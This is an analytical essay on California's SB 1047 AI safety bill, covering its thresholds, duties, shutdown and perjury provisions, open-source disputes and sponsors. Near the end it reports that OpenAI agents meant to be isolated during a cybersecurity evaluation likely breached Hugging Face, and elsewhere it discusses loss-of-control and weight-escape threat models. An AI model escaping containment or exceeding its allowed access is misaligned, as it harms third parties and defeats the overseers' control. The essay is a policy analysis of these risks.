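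a16z was also uneasy about letting officials move the threshold, and complained that the bill put no guardrails on the process. Under the enrolled text the agency had to consider the scientific literature, comparable federal rules and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the result. The harshest regulation it could write would still leave a $5 million model alone. A later legislature could lower the dollar floor, and the Assembly committee expected that this might become necessary if 10^26 models became cheap and proved dangerous. Small firms had some reason to worry about that, but it would have taken a new law.

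Midha's point about better algorithms suggests a different problem, that the bill would have covered too little. If developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability, a dangerous model may eventually cost far less than $100 million and fall outside the bill. Newsom also objected to the size threshold.

### The harms that counted

A developer had to guard against critical harm, which the bill defined as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

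- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct, where it acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
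- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A legislator could worry about the weapons and the cyberattacks without believing in extinction, because in both cases the attacker can be a person using the model. The legislator only had to think that a future model might give such people significant help. Even Midha had granted that AI could be somewhat useful to attackers.

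The wording about a model's own conduct sounds more like Skynet, and some of the bill's backers probably had that in mind, but it also covers more ordinary events. A bank could let a model move money with little supervision, and the model could defraud customers of $600 million. A model running a chemical plant could ignore a safety limit and kill hundreds of people. Someone who finds a *Terminator* scenario absurd can still want developers to test for these failures. "Limited human oversight" is also a fairly low bar, which a model can meet without escaping anyone's control.

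The $500 million figure is probably the clearest sign of the scale of harm the legislature had in mind, since a law concerned only with extinction would not have needed it. Extinction falls within the definition because anything that kills everybody also causes mass casualties, but the duties begin at a much lower level of harm. A developer would have had to meet them even if every legislator had agreed that extinction was impossible.

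Three exclusions narrowed the definition further. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, if the model had been combined with other software and contributed nothing material to the harm, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable it. The first exclusion addresses part of Midha's complaint that models are neutral tools like databases, because a developer would not have been in breach if its model only repeated what was in a public library.

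Opponents had a fair case that the bill was vague here. It never defines "mass casualties", and judges would have had considerable room to interpret "comparable severity". Vagueness is a reason to worry about how a law will work in practice, but it is little evidence of whether the drafters expected the end of the world.

### What a developer would have had to do

Before training began, the company with the $150 million model would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, which the bill calls advanced persistent threats. It would also have needed the ability to shut down the training, the model and any derivatives under its control. When shutting them down, it would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Fear of theft is enough to justify the security measures. A shutdown is useful against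 any ongoing harm, such as an attack by a criminal who has gained access to the model.

The company then had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm, how those tests would deal with later modifications, and in what circumstances it would shut the model down. It had to make a senior employee responsible for ensuring that staff followed the protocol. It also had to review the protocol every year and publish a copy, from which it could remove trade secrets and anything that endangered public safety.

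The bill required a developer to test a model before releasing it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law. To judge whether a developer had met it, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. That comparison is hard to reconcile with a belief in extinction. If every company were seriously risking human survival, being as careful as the others would be no defence. The standard makes more sense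 for hazards that society will tolerate at some level.

After release, the company had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and file a compliance statement within 30 days and every year afterwards. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation caused injury, loss or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum civil penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, which for this company would be $15 million and then $45 million. The Attorney General could also ask for damages or an injunction. These penalties might deter carelessness about disasters that people survive, but no one could collect them after human extinction.

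The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. They protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one too small to be a covered model, even if the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection, and the company had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The argument for these provisions is that staff learn about dangers before the state does, and it would apply equally to a drug company or an airline.

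The bill also required the operator of a very large computing cluster to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to switch off that customer's machines. This applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 12 days. Without these checks, an operator might unknowingly rent machines to a criminal. Banks check their customers' identities for a similar reason, to stop money laundering.

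CalCompute, the public computing cluster, is the part of the bill that least fits the portrayal. It was meant to give researchers and others wider access to computing power, and the bill named the University of California as the preferred host. If the sponsors had designed the bill to harm AI research, as Chau argued, they would probably not have offered researchers more computing power. But CalCompute still needed funding, and a sceptic could say it was included to win over academics and small companies, so it is only modest evidence against Chau's argument.

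### The case that fear of losing control shaped the text

Critics can point to the Assembly committee's analysis of 18 June, which calls the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" and identifies the danger as "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction", words taken from the open letter by AI company employees. The committee also calls regulation especially urgent because of "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". It then quotes at length from a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and reproduces the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. A reader who learned about the bill from this analysis would reasonably conclude that extinction was the main reason for it.

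The committee's analysis could also have mattered in court. As a16z observed, judges may look to a law's purpose and legislative history when its words are ambiguous, and the bill ended with an instruction to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. A judge deciding what counted as a comparably grave harm might have consulted the analysis.

Earlier drafts came closer to this way of thinking. The March draft barred a developer from beginning training if there was an unreasonable risk that a person "or the covered model itself" might use the model's dangerous abilities to cause critical harm, so it treated the model as a possible cause of harm in its own right. A developer could avoid most of the duties only by certifying, before training, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called a later form of this exemption a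 "catch-22", since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and removed it. Requiring so much caution before training is easier to explain if the drafters thought that training itself could be dangerous.

Traces of the idea remain in the enrolled text. A safety incident could be a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", or the "escape" of its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The shutdown requirement applied to training, when the public has no access to the model. The protocol also had to explain how the company's tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model in a harmful way. That possibility comes close to the intelligence explosion that Ball described, although the requirement would apply equally to a criminal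 who used one model to build another.

One June amendment also addressed a concern about harm far short of extinction. The earlier draft excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The committee objected that this might excuse the maker of an autonomous robot "that goes on a stabbing spree", because the maker could have used a knife instead. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to exclude only information available elsewhere, and the committee narrowed the exclusion to that.

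Critics also saw the bill's focus on models as a sign of the sponsors' beliefs. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the dispute as whether AI laws should regulate "the models and the developers or the applications and uses". People who worry about deepfakes or biased hiring tools usually want rules for those uses. The Assembly committee described the bill as resting on the notion that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", which does sound like the view of people who think the model itself is dangerous.

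But there is a more ordinary reason to start with the model. The same general-purpose system can write advertisements, find flaws in software and answer questions about chemistry, so a legislator worried about weapons has no single application to regulate. The developer is also the only party that can test a model before anyone else has it. Existing laws against terrorism and hacking, which a16z thought sufficient, punish the attacker but don't oblige the company that made the tool to check what it can do. Three prominent AI researchers and an expert on internet law gave this kind of reason in a letter endorsing the bill, which Lovely quoted, warning that people could misuse AI "to attack critical infrastructure" and "develop dangerous weapons".

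Lofgren was partly right, because fear of losing control of AI influenced the drafting and still shows in some of the wording. But losing control of a model is a much broader worry than extinction, and includes the bank fraud and the chemical plant. Nearly all of the enrolled text would make sense to a legislator who put the chance of extinction at zero. The requirement about models creating other models is probably the hardest to explain without the sponsors' more speculative fears, and it is one item in one document that the developer had to write. Similarly, one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models was for a specialist in AI safety, while others were for experts on weapons and on the security of critical infrastructure, and for members of the open-source community and the AI industry.

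### The named harms in 2025 and 2026

When Midha called safety concerns "largely science fiction", the harms in the bill were mostly hypothetical. The cyber risk has since become harder to dismiss. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. This classification reflects OpenAI's judgement of what the model can do, not damage it has done. In July 2026, an intrusion hit the platform Hugging Face. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, was likely responsible. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated. As far as is known, the attack fell far short of the bill's threshold of mass casualties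 or $500 million in damage, but it was the sort of unsupervised conduct that critics had found fanciful.

Neither event tests the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The evidence on biological weapons doesn't test it either, though it is more favourable to Midha. A randomised trial published in 2026 found that AI did not significantly improve what novices could do in biology. The trial used models from mid-2025 and studied novices, so it does not establish what newer models can do or how much a model would help a trained biologist.

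## The claim that the backers hid their aims: jail, the "kill switch" and open-source AI

Jeffries and Ball found the bill's moderate wording hard to reconcile with the views of its best-known sponsor, the Center for AI Safety. They argued that the center's head feared that AI could cause human extinction, and that its other proposals would have restricted much smaller models than SB 1047 covered. They reasoned that a law making a few rich companies test their products would hardly satisfy people with such views, so the bill's real aim must be a ban.

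The claim is partly reasonable, because an organisation that has asked for tighter limits elsewhere will probably ask for them again once it has won a milder law. But it can want more later without hiding a ban in the present bill, just as an anti-smoking group might like to end tobacco sales and still be candid about a bill that bans smoking in restaurants. Any plan to stop AI through SB 1047 would have to appear in the bill's wording. Opponents pointed to three provisions, saying that a perjury clause could put founders in jail, that no developer could meet the standard of proof, and that no open-source model could satisfy the shutdown duty.

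The legislature rewrote all three provisions during 2024, so whether a claim about them was true depends on when someone made it. The dates below come from LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

| Version | Confidence required in the model's safety | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Form of the compliance report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous abilities | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Certificate, with a perjury penalty |
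| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | Certificate, with a perjury penalty |
| 20 June and 3 July | "Reasonable assurance" | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Certificate, with a perjury penalty |
| Final text, after the August amendments | "Reasonable care" | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controls | Statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |

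### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Nation (2024) reported another version of the claim, that founders faced jail for innocent paperwork mistakes.

The bill did contain a criminal penalty at the time. It required a senior officer of the company to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Nobody had hidden this. The official digest at the top of the California Legislature's 5 June text stated that the bill was "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". A later digest on Plural Policy, a site that tracks state bills, shows that the July version kept the clause.

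Perjury, however, requires a deliberate lie. Wiener compared the certificate to a tax return or a driving licence application, where a false statement is a crime only if the person knows it is false. He wrote that honest mistakes and wrong predictions about a model would not count. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, supports him. California's test requires the defendant to have "willfully" stated that something was true while knowing it was not. The commentary adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them, because intent is so hard to prove.

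An officer who certifies that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a nerve agent, and believes it, does not commit perjury even if someone later uses the model to make one. The officer would commit perjury by certifying that the company's testers had found nothing when they had reported that the model gave working instructions. The crime is lying, not failing to foresee misuse, so Y Combinator's claim was false under every version of the bill.

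Under a clause in the spring drafts, a developer that honestly but wrongly concluded its model was exempt from most of the duties still counted as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. The Assembly removed that exemption in June, so the clause no longer had a purpose.

a16z made a more careful argument. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, though it gave the legal test as willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the relevant facts. Its concern was what the officer had to swear to. The certificate had to describe the nature and size of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. These are forecasts, and it is harder to say when a forecast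 is a lie. If an engineer had once emailed the officer about a remote danger, and the officer left it out, a prosecutor could later argue that the omission was deliberate.

a16z expected lawyers to respond by telling companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial reporting, where analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount. This is a fair criticism of the clause, and Brookings also mentions a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse it. But a16z went too far in claiming that officers might face charges for omitting a dire consequence "regardless of likelihood", since the certificate asked only about harms the model might *reasonably* cause.

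The two sides' letters quote a16z's original warning differently. Wiener quoted it as a warning of criminal liability for "model developers", while a16z quoted it as a warning about "startups and their founders". The first version is literally true, because a developer that lied to the state could face charges. The second is true only of start-ups that trained a covered model, which few could afford to do.

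Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* correctly said that the threat of prison was real, citing the perjury clause and the maximum sentence of four years. It then suggested that an AI company might face a perjury investigation if a criminal wrote his own malicious code and used the company's AI only for the email that delivered it. It compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had driven a Mustang. But perjury would depend on what the company had told the state, not on what its customer did. A closer comparison would be prosecuting a carmaker for swearing to crash-test results it knew were false.

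The August amendments removed the perjury clause. According to Brookings, the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in official documents would apply instead. This resolved a16z's reasonable complaint about attaching a prison sentence to a matter of judgement, but Brookings doubted that it would make much practical difference, because perjury convictions are so rare.

### Proof that a model is harmless

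Brookings describes a common claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could end in catastrophe. Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible". They were right about that, because nobody can test everything a large model might do, and methods for finding its hidden abilities are still immature.

The spring drafts gave this claim some support, because they exempted developers that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had dangerous abilities. Under the California Legislature's text of 8 April, developers also had to rule out that the model was close to having such abilities, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications by other people. This test was severe, since a developer might fail it if there was one plausible way to modify the model to help with a weapon.

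Even in April, a developer that could not provide near-proof of safety could still train its model if it took the bill's other precautions and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Providing near-proof would have exempted the developer from most of the bill's duties.

Wiener's amendments of 5 June replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance" and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". According to Brookings, the Caltech letter came out while that wording was in the bill. The letter's description of the standard was therefore false when the researchers published it.

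a16z had read the definition, and its objection was that the definition ruled out certainty but gave no idea how much less would do. "Reasonable assurance" is not an empty phrase, because auditors use it to mean a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty, but there was no established body of court decisions applying it to AI. The firm also noted that courts may strike down vague laws, particularly those with criminal penalties. This was a stronger point than either the jail claim or the proof claim on its own. Under the July text, an officer would have had to swear, at the risk of prosecution, that the company met a standard nobody had fully defined.

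In August the legislature changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which depends on how a developer behaved rather than how confident it can be in the result. A company that tests its model thoroughly and still misses a danger might fail the old standard but meet the new one. Brookings thought the new standard was probably less demanding but more predictable, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years.

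The commentary also suggests that the false claim about proof helped get the older standard removed from the bill. If so, the misreading did the backers real harm. It is hard to know, because a16z's accurate complaint about the definition was reason enough to make the same change.

### The shutdown duty

Once someone has downloaded an open-source model, its developer can't shut down that copy. If developers had to be able to shut down every copy, they could not lawfully release any covered model as open source. That would come close to the ban critics suspected, at least for the largest models.

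The objection is older than the venture capital firms' campaign. On 3 April, the California Chamber of Commerce's advocacy site reported that the chamber had written to legislators to argue that the shutdown requirement, together with liability for uses a developer could not control, would discourage companies from open-sourcing their models (CalChamber, 2024). This was an ordinary business objection that did not rely on anyone's beliefs about doomsday.

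The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, made a similar argument in a statement that THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted in August. The statement was already out of date, because it described a performance test that Wiener had dropped in June. In the same statement, the alliance conceded that the bill was "not targeting open source development specifically". The alliance had good reason to look for a hidden attack on open-source AI, and evidently did not think it had found one.

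The April wording justified some alarm. It defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives on any computer in the possession of "a person", which included any individual or company. Read literally, that covered copies on the computer of a stranger who had downloaded the model. Wiener wrote in July that he believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. Brookings makes the stronger claim that earlier versions "unambiguously" required the developer to have control. The drafters may have intended that limit, but the April text does not include it.

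By 5 June the definition covered computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. Most open-source licences fit that description because anyone can accept them, but the exclusion did not use the bill's defined term, "open-source artificial intelligence model", so readers had to work this out for themselves. The chamber rightly called the exclusion unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

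The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then rewrote the definition. A full shutdown now applied to training, to "a covered model", and to all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Since the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, the shutdown requirement did not seem to cover a downloaded copy on someone else's computer. The committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", and explained that a developer could build the shutdown into the machines that trained or ran the model rather than into the model itself. Wiener accepted the changes at the June hearing and spoke of encouraging innovation in open-source AI, according to the CalMatters transcript.

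a16z noticed that only the derivatives had to be under the developer's control. The words "a covered model" had no such limit, so the firm argued that the duty applied to every covered model, including those a developer had given away.

Wiener's reading was probably better. If every downloaded copy still counted as "a covered model", the limit on derivatives would achieve very little, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The legislative history also supported him, because it included the committee's assurance that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

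A literal reading could also have helped developers. The June definition required only the cessation of "any" of the three items, and the European Audiovisual Observatory likewise summarised the list with "either" and "or". A company that could halt only its training runs might have claimed to comply. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model that had cost more than $100 million would not want to depend on how a judge interpreted the definition. Brookings calls the claim that the duty would kill open-source AI "more ambiguous" than the other misrepresentations, which seems right for the summer of 2024.

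The firm's two other objections to the shutdown duty were weaker. It argued that developers can't know before training whether a model will be covered, so they would all have to install a kill switch. But the thresholds were based on computing power and its cost, which a company has to plan before training starts. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they can a back door in encrypted software. That is a serious problem if the switch is remote-control code hidden inside a model, but much less so if a company only has to be able to turn off its own machines, which is all the committee's version would have required.

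In August 2024 the legislature added "controlled by a developer" to the bill after "a covered model", and changed "any" to "all". After that, the claim that open-source developers had to keep a kill switch over downloaded models was false.

### The liability that remained

The California Legislature's final text treated open and closed models differently in practice. It barred the release of a model if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined later modifications to include removing the model's safeguards. Brookings cites evidence that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open-source models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

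SB 1047 could have prevented the open release of a model while allowing the closed release of an equally capable one. For example, two companies might each have a model that could help someone attack a power grid if its safeguards were removed. If one company offered its model only through its own website, where it could filter requests and close suspicious accounts, and the other published the weights, a jury might well find that only the first had taken reasonable care.

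Other provisions would have added to the difficulty. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability for what users do, but the bill would have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating it, or that shifted that liability to users in return for access. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative. That is hard when anyone can alter the model, although the duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible".

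In his July letter, Wiener defended the bill's treatment of open source by citing an advisory council and a seat for the open-source community on the new board. a16z replied that the bill contained no actual protection, and that its only specific benefit was a mention of tax credits, which the legislature would have had to enact separately. The firm was right that a seat on a board is not an exemption. It also feared that the council's guidelines would become a second set of rules for open models, and that the Attorney General might sue developers who departed from them. Courts sometimes use official guidance to decide what is reasonable, so this could have happened, but nothing in the bill required it.

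Wiener and Brookings both replied that negligence law already applied to AI developers, so SB 1047 would burden open models only where it required more than existing law. a16z disputed this, pointing out that most software comes with a contract and that, where there is one, California courts generally do not let a customer sue for negligence over purely financial losses. That argument holds up well for a business whose software stops working, but poorly for the harms that mattered most in SB 1047, because people killed or injured in an attack have suffered more than a financial loss and have usually signed no contract with the developer.

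At that point the dispute was about future models. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations in training. Meta was an obvious candidate to eventually release an open model trained on that scale. It told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that people had downloaded its Llama 3 model 20 million times since April. Kevin McKinley, a policy manager at Meta, told the newspaper's editorial board that the company agreed with Wiener's goals and his description of the bill but still worried about open-source innovation. He called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta could hold that view, and lobby hard on it, without believing that Wiener was hiding anything.

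### What the amendments suggest about the backers' aims

A ban hidden in the bill would most likely have been in the perjury clause, the standard of proof or the shutdown duty, and the backers gave up or narrowed all three. The June changes to the shutdown duty are the stronger evidence against a hidden ban, because the bill was then passing with hardly a vote against it and Wiener was under less pressure to weaken it. By August the opposition had grown and Anthropic had said what changes it wanted in return for its support, so even someone with a secret plan might have had to make concessions.

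The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, considered many of the August concessions improvements but described a few as big compromises that weakened the bill's protections. In Brookings' view, one change that Anthropic had requested significantly reduced the bill's power to protect the public, because it limited lawsuits over careless safety practices that had not yet led to harm.

Critics had better grounds for complaining that the backers made the bill sound milder than it was. In July, Wiener called it "light touch" and wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the state could also act on an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings also slightly understated the Attorney General's power under the final version, reporting that the office could sue only once critical harm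 had occurred or was imminent. In the enrolled text, a condition of that kind applies to the financial penalties but not to injunctions, which are listed separately.

Chau cited another example in August. The Center for AI Safety had advertised the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division", a headline that From the New World called clearly misleading. The complaint had some merit, since another agency would have taken over updating the thresholds. But the compliance reports would have gone to the Attorney General, so the change went beyond renaming the division.

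These were exaggerations in the bill's favour by its supporters. They concern when the state could sue and which office would write the rules, and the bill is still not a ban once they are corrected. Jeffries and Ball's inference may still be a fair guide to what the Center for AI Safety would have asked for next.

### From the campaign to Congress

In early August Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose start-up a16z had backed, opposed the bill in an opinion article in *Fortune*. She argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI, and that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every possible use of their models. The second claim was wrong, since the bill did not cover small developers and did not require anyone to predict every use of a model. The first was arguable until the legislature amended the definition a few weeks later.

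Y Combinator had warned in June of a "de facto ban" on open-source development, and a16z had sent its letter to Wiener only days before Li's article appeared. This timing does not show that she took the argument from either firm, since the Chamber of Commerce had been making it since April and the Assembly committee wrote in June that the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers. Li could also have read the clause herself and been worried by the same wording a16z had noticed.

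Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, then wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, issued her own statement against it. *Lies and deception*, a post in Lovely's newsletter, describes how each intervention supported the next. Pelosi cited both Li and the House members approvingly. OpenAI soon followed with a letter that, according to the post, contained few arguments of its own but cited the opposition of Pelosi and her colleagues as a reason for a veto.

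Li, a leading scientist, opposed the bill, as did eight members of Congress, former Speaker Pelosi and OpenAI. Their agreement was much weaker evidence about what the shutdown clause meant than it would have looked to a governor, because Pelosi was partly relying on Li and OpenAI was partly relying on Pelosi. The politicians did have separate objections, such as Lofgren's view that much of the subject belonged to the federal government. But their letter and statement came out in mid-August, about when the Appropriations Committee passed the bill and before the amended text appeared on 19 August.

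Gandhi quickly replied to Pelosi and the eight representatives in *Setting the Record Straight*, a letter on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. He found it surprising that they would try to obstruct a state's AI law when Congress could not agree on its own.

Critics who made the open-source claim mostly did not use doomsday language. According to Brookings, Li's objections were about coders and shutdown switches. Pelosi called the bill "ill informed", which is a charge of ignorance rather than of a hidden plan. Lofgren's remark about "hypothetical existential risks" came closest, but she was criticising the bill's priorities.

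Some of the borrowing went in the other direction. In his August newsletter, Chau listed Pelosi, the House Democrats, Li, Andrew Ng and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica as proof that opposition came "from all corners of America". He then called SB 1047 "a microcosm of Doomer influence". Li and Pelosi are not known to have made that claim, but Chau used their names to support it.

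## Who sponsored and supported the bill

The registered supporters at SB 1047's first hearing, on 2 April 2024, did bear some resemblance to the "doomer cult" portrayal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists 41 organisations in favour, including the three sponsors. At least a dozen worked on AI safety, among them Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and student groups at Harvard and MIT. Many of the rest were small technology companies. The committee said the bill had the support of "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", but the only union body on the list was a district council of iron workers. The nine registered opponents were all business associations.

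By mid-September more than 100 organisations and companies had endorsed the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). That count comes from one of the bill's sponsors, but the new endorsers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the software company Notion, neither of which is an AI safety group. The claim that a small, inward-looking group was behind the bill was therefore much closer to the truth in April than in September. It also fits the people who helped write the bill better than those who endorsed it later. Critics sensibly concentrated on the writers, above all Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety.

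### The Center for AI Safety's money and beliefs

Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism, gave the center four grants totaling about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records $5.16 million for general support in November 2022 and lists the other three: $4.03 million in April 2023, $1.43 million for a philosophy fellowship and conference prizes, and $1.87 million in October 2023. Critics usually gave a figure of about $10 million, which if anything understated the connection.

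The last of these was an "exit grant", which Open Philanthropy (2023) expected to cover about a year of the center's operations. The foundation was therefore winding down its support four months before Wiener introduced the bill. But a year from October 2023 covers the whole campaign, including the veto, so the money probably helped keep the center running throughout. The grants went to the center, a research charity, while the bill's formal sponsor was the center's separate lobbying arm, the Action Fund. The grants are evidence of who built up the organisation behind the sponsor, but not of who paid for the lobbying.

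The center was open with legislators about its beliefs. In its letter to the Senate committee, it quoted its own 2023 statement on extinction, which Time says more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed. It also cited a warning from the head of the federal financial regulator that AI could cause a market meltdown, and a statement from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that it was no longer obvious that the next generation of models would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

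In 2023 Hendrycks wrote that "my p(doom) > 80%" and that it had been about 20 per cent two years earlier. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reproduces his words on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the danger of AI. A Time profile of him from about the same period reported a conditional prediction, that an international AI arms race would have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

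The condition matters because if he had thought an arms race 75 per cent likely and the danger without one negligible, the overall risk would have been 60 per cent. The two figures are consistent only if he thought a race was almost certain, or that the world was about as dangerous without one.

The 80 per cent estimate that critics cited was Hendrycks's own. He also told Time that he would have to work for another 20 years at most, because by then either AI would be doing his job or he and everyone else would be dead. Remarks like that might bring Andreessen's word "millenarian" to mind. But Hendrycks was willing to change his estimate, which he had quadrupled in two years, and he blamed the danger on competition between companies and between armies, which governments might restrain. Prophecies of the end of the world don't usually depend on political decisions such as whether to sign a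 treaty.

His estimate was high even among people who worry about AI, but the worry itself was common in his profession. The same website quotes Geoffrey Hinton putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent and Yoshua Bengio putting the chance of catastrophe at around 20 per cent. The people quoted are not a fair sample, because the website collects alarming quotations. It also cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two leading AI conferences, in which 48 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but a belief held in some form by nearly half the respondents is not confined to a sect.

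To outsiders, the bill's backers could easily look like a cult. As late as September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss a 10 or 20 per cent chance of extinction, and sometimes far more. Californian legislators in 2024 may well have been hearing such numbers for the first time, from an organisation they had never heard of.

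### Who wrote the text

Goldman (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks played "a big role in drafting" the bill. Pirate Wires and Ball went further and said that the center had effectively written it. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described a more modest role on a podcast in May, saying that the fund had provided "technical advising" and that Wiener and his staff had "made the final call on all of the inclusions". These accounts don't really conflict, because supplying text is part of an outside sponsor's role and a senator can still make the final decisions about it.

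The order of events is evidence against the idea that the center sought out a compliant legislator. According to Calvin, Wiener had already published his outline when he asked the future sponsors to help him develop it. The center set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking it for advice, and a charity may do only limited lobbying. Wiener then invited the fund to become a sponsor.

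The center also lost control of much of the text later. The Assembly's privacy committee rewrote the shutdown clause in June, and Anthropic's requests shaped many of the August changes. It is fair to say that the center wrote the March draft, but not the version that reached Newsom.

### Gray Swan

The most damaging story about Hendrycks was that he was a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models, while he was helping with a bill that would require developers to test their models and hire outside auditors. Gorrell (2024) described the connection in a Pirate Wires article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*.

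Some copies of this report are dated 19 June 2024, but the copy on Pirate Wires (2024) is dated 19 July. The later date must be right, because the full text describes testimony that Hendrycks gave to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July. The date matters because the Senate had passed the bill in May, while Gray Swan was still operating in secret, so senators probably knew nothing about his stake when they voted.

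Gray Swan launched with two products, Shade and Cygnet. In reply to the accusation, Hendrycks said that the bill's audits would resemble an accountant's, checking whether a company had done what it said it would do, and that Gray Swan had no intention of offering them. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would need test data from somewhere, and that Shade could supply it. That was a good answer, since a company that sells smoke detectors profits from a fire code even if it never inspects a building. Pirate Wires also pointed out that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, while Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

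The report originally stated, incorrectly, that the new Frontier Model Division would choose the auditors, which would have made it much easier for a well-connected company to win business. The editors corrected this to say only that the bill allowed third-party audits.

On 25 July, six days after the report, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it held no position on SB 1047 and would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Astral Codex Ten valued the shares at about $20 million and cited the sacrifice as a sign that he was incorruptible. The valuation comes from an admirer, and shares in a company that launched the week before are hard to value with much confidence.

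Hendrycks had a conflict of interest because he owned shares in Gray Swan while advising on the bill, and divesting in July did not change that. His stake is a good reason to scrutinize the clauses that might have made Gray Swan money, mainly those on testing and auditing. But outside audits are a common requirement in other industries, and many firms could have competed for the work. The stake has no bearing on whether $500 million was the right threshold for critical harm or whether employees needed protection for reporting dangers.

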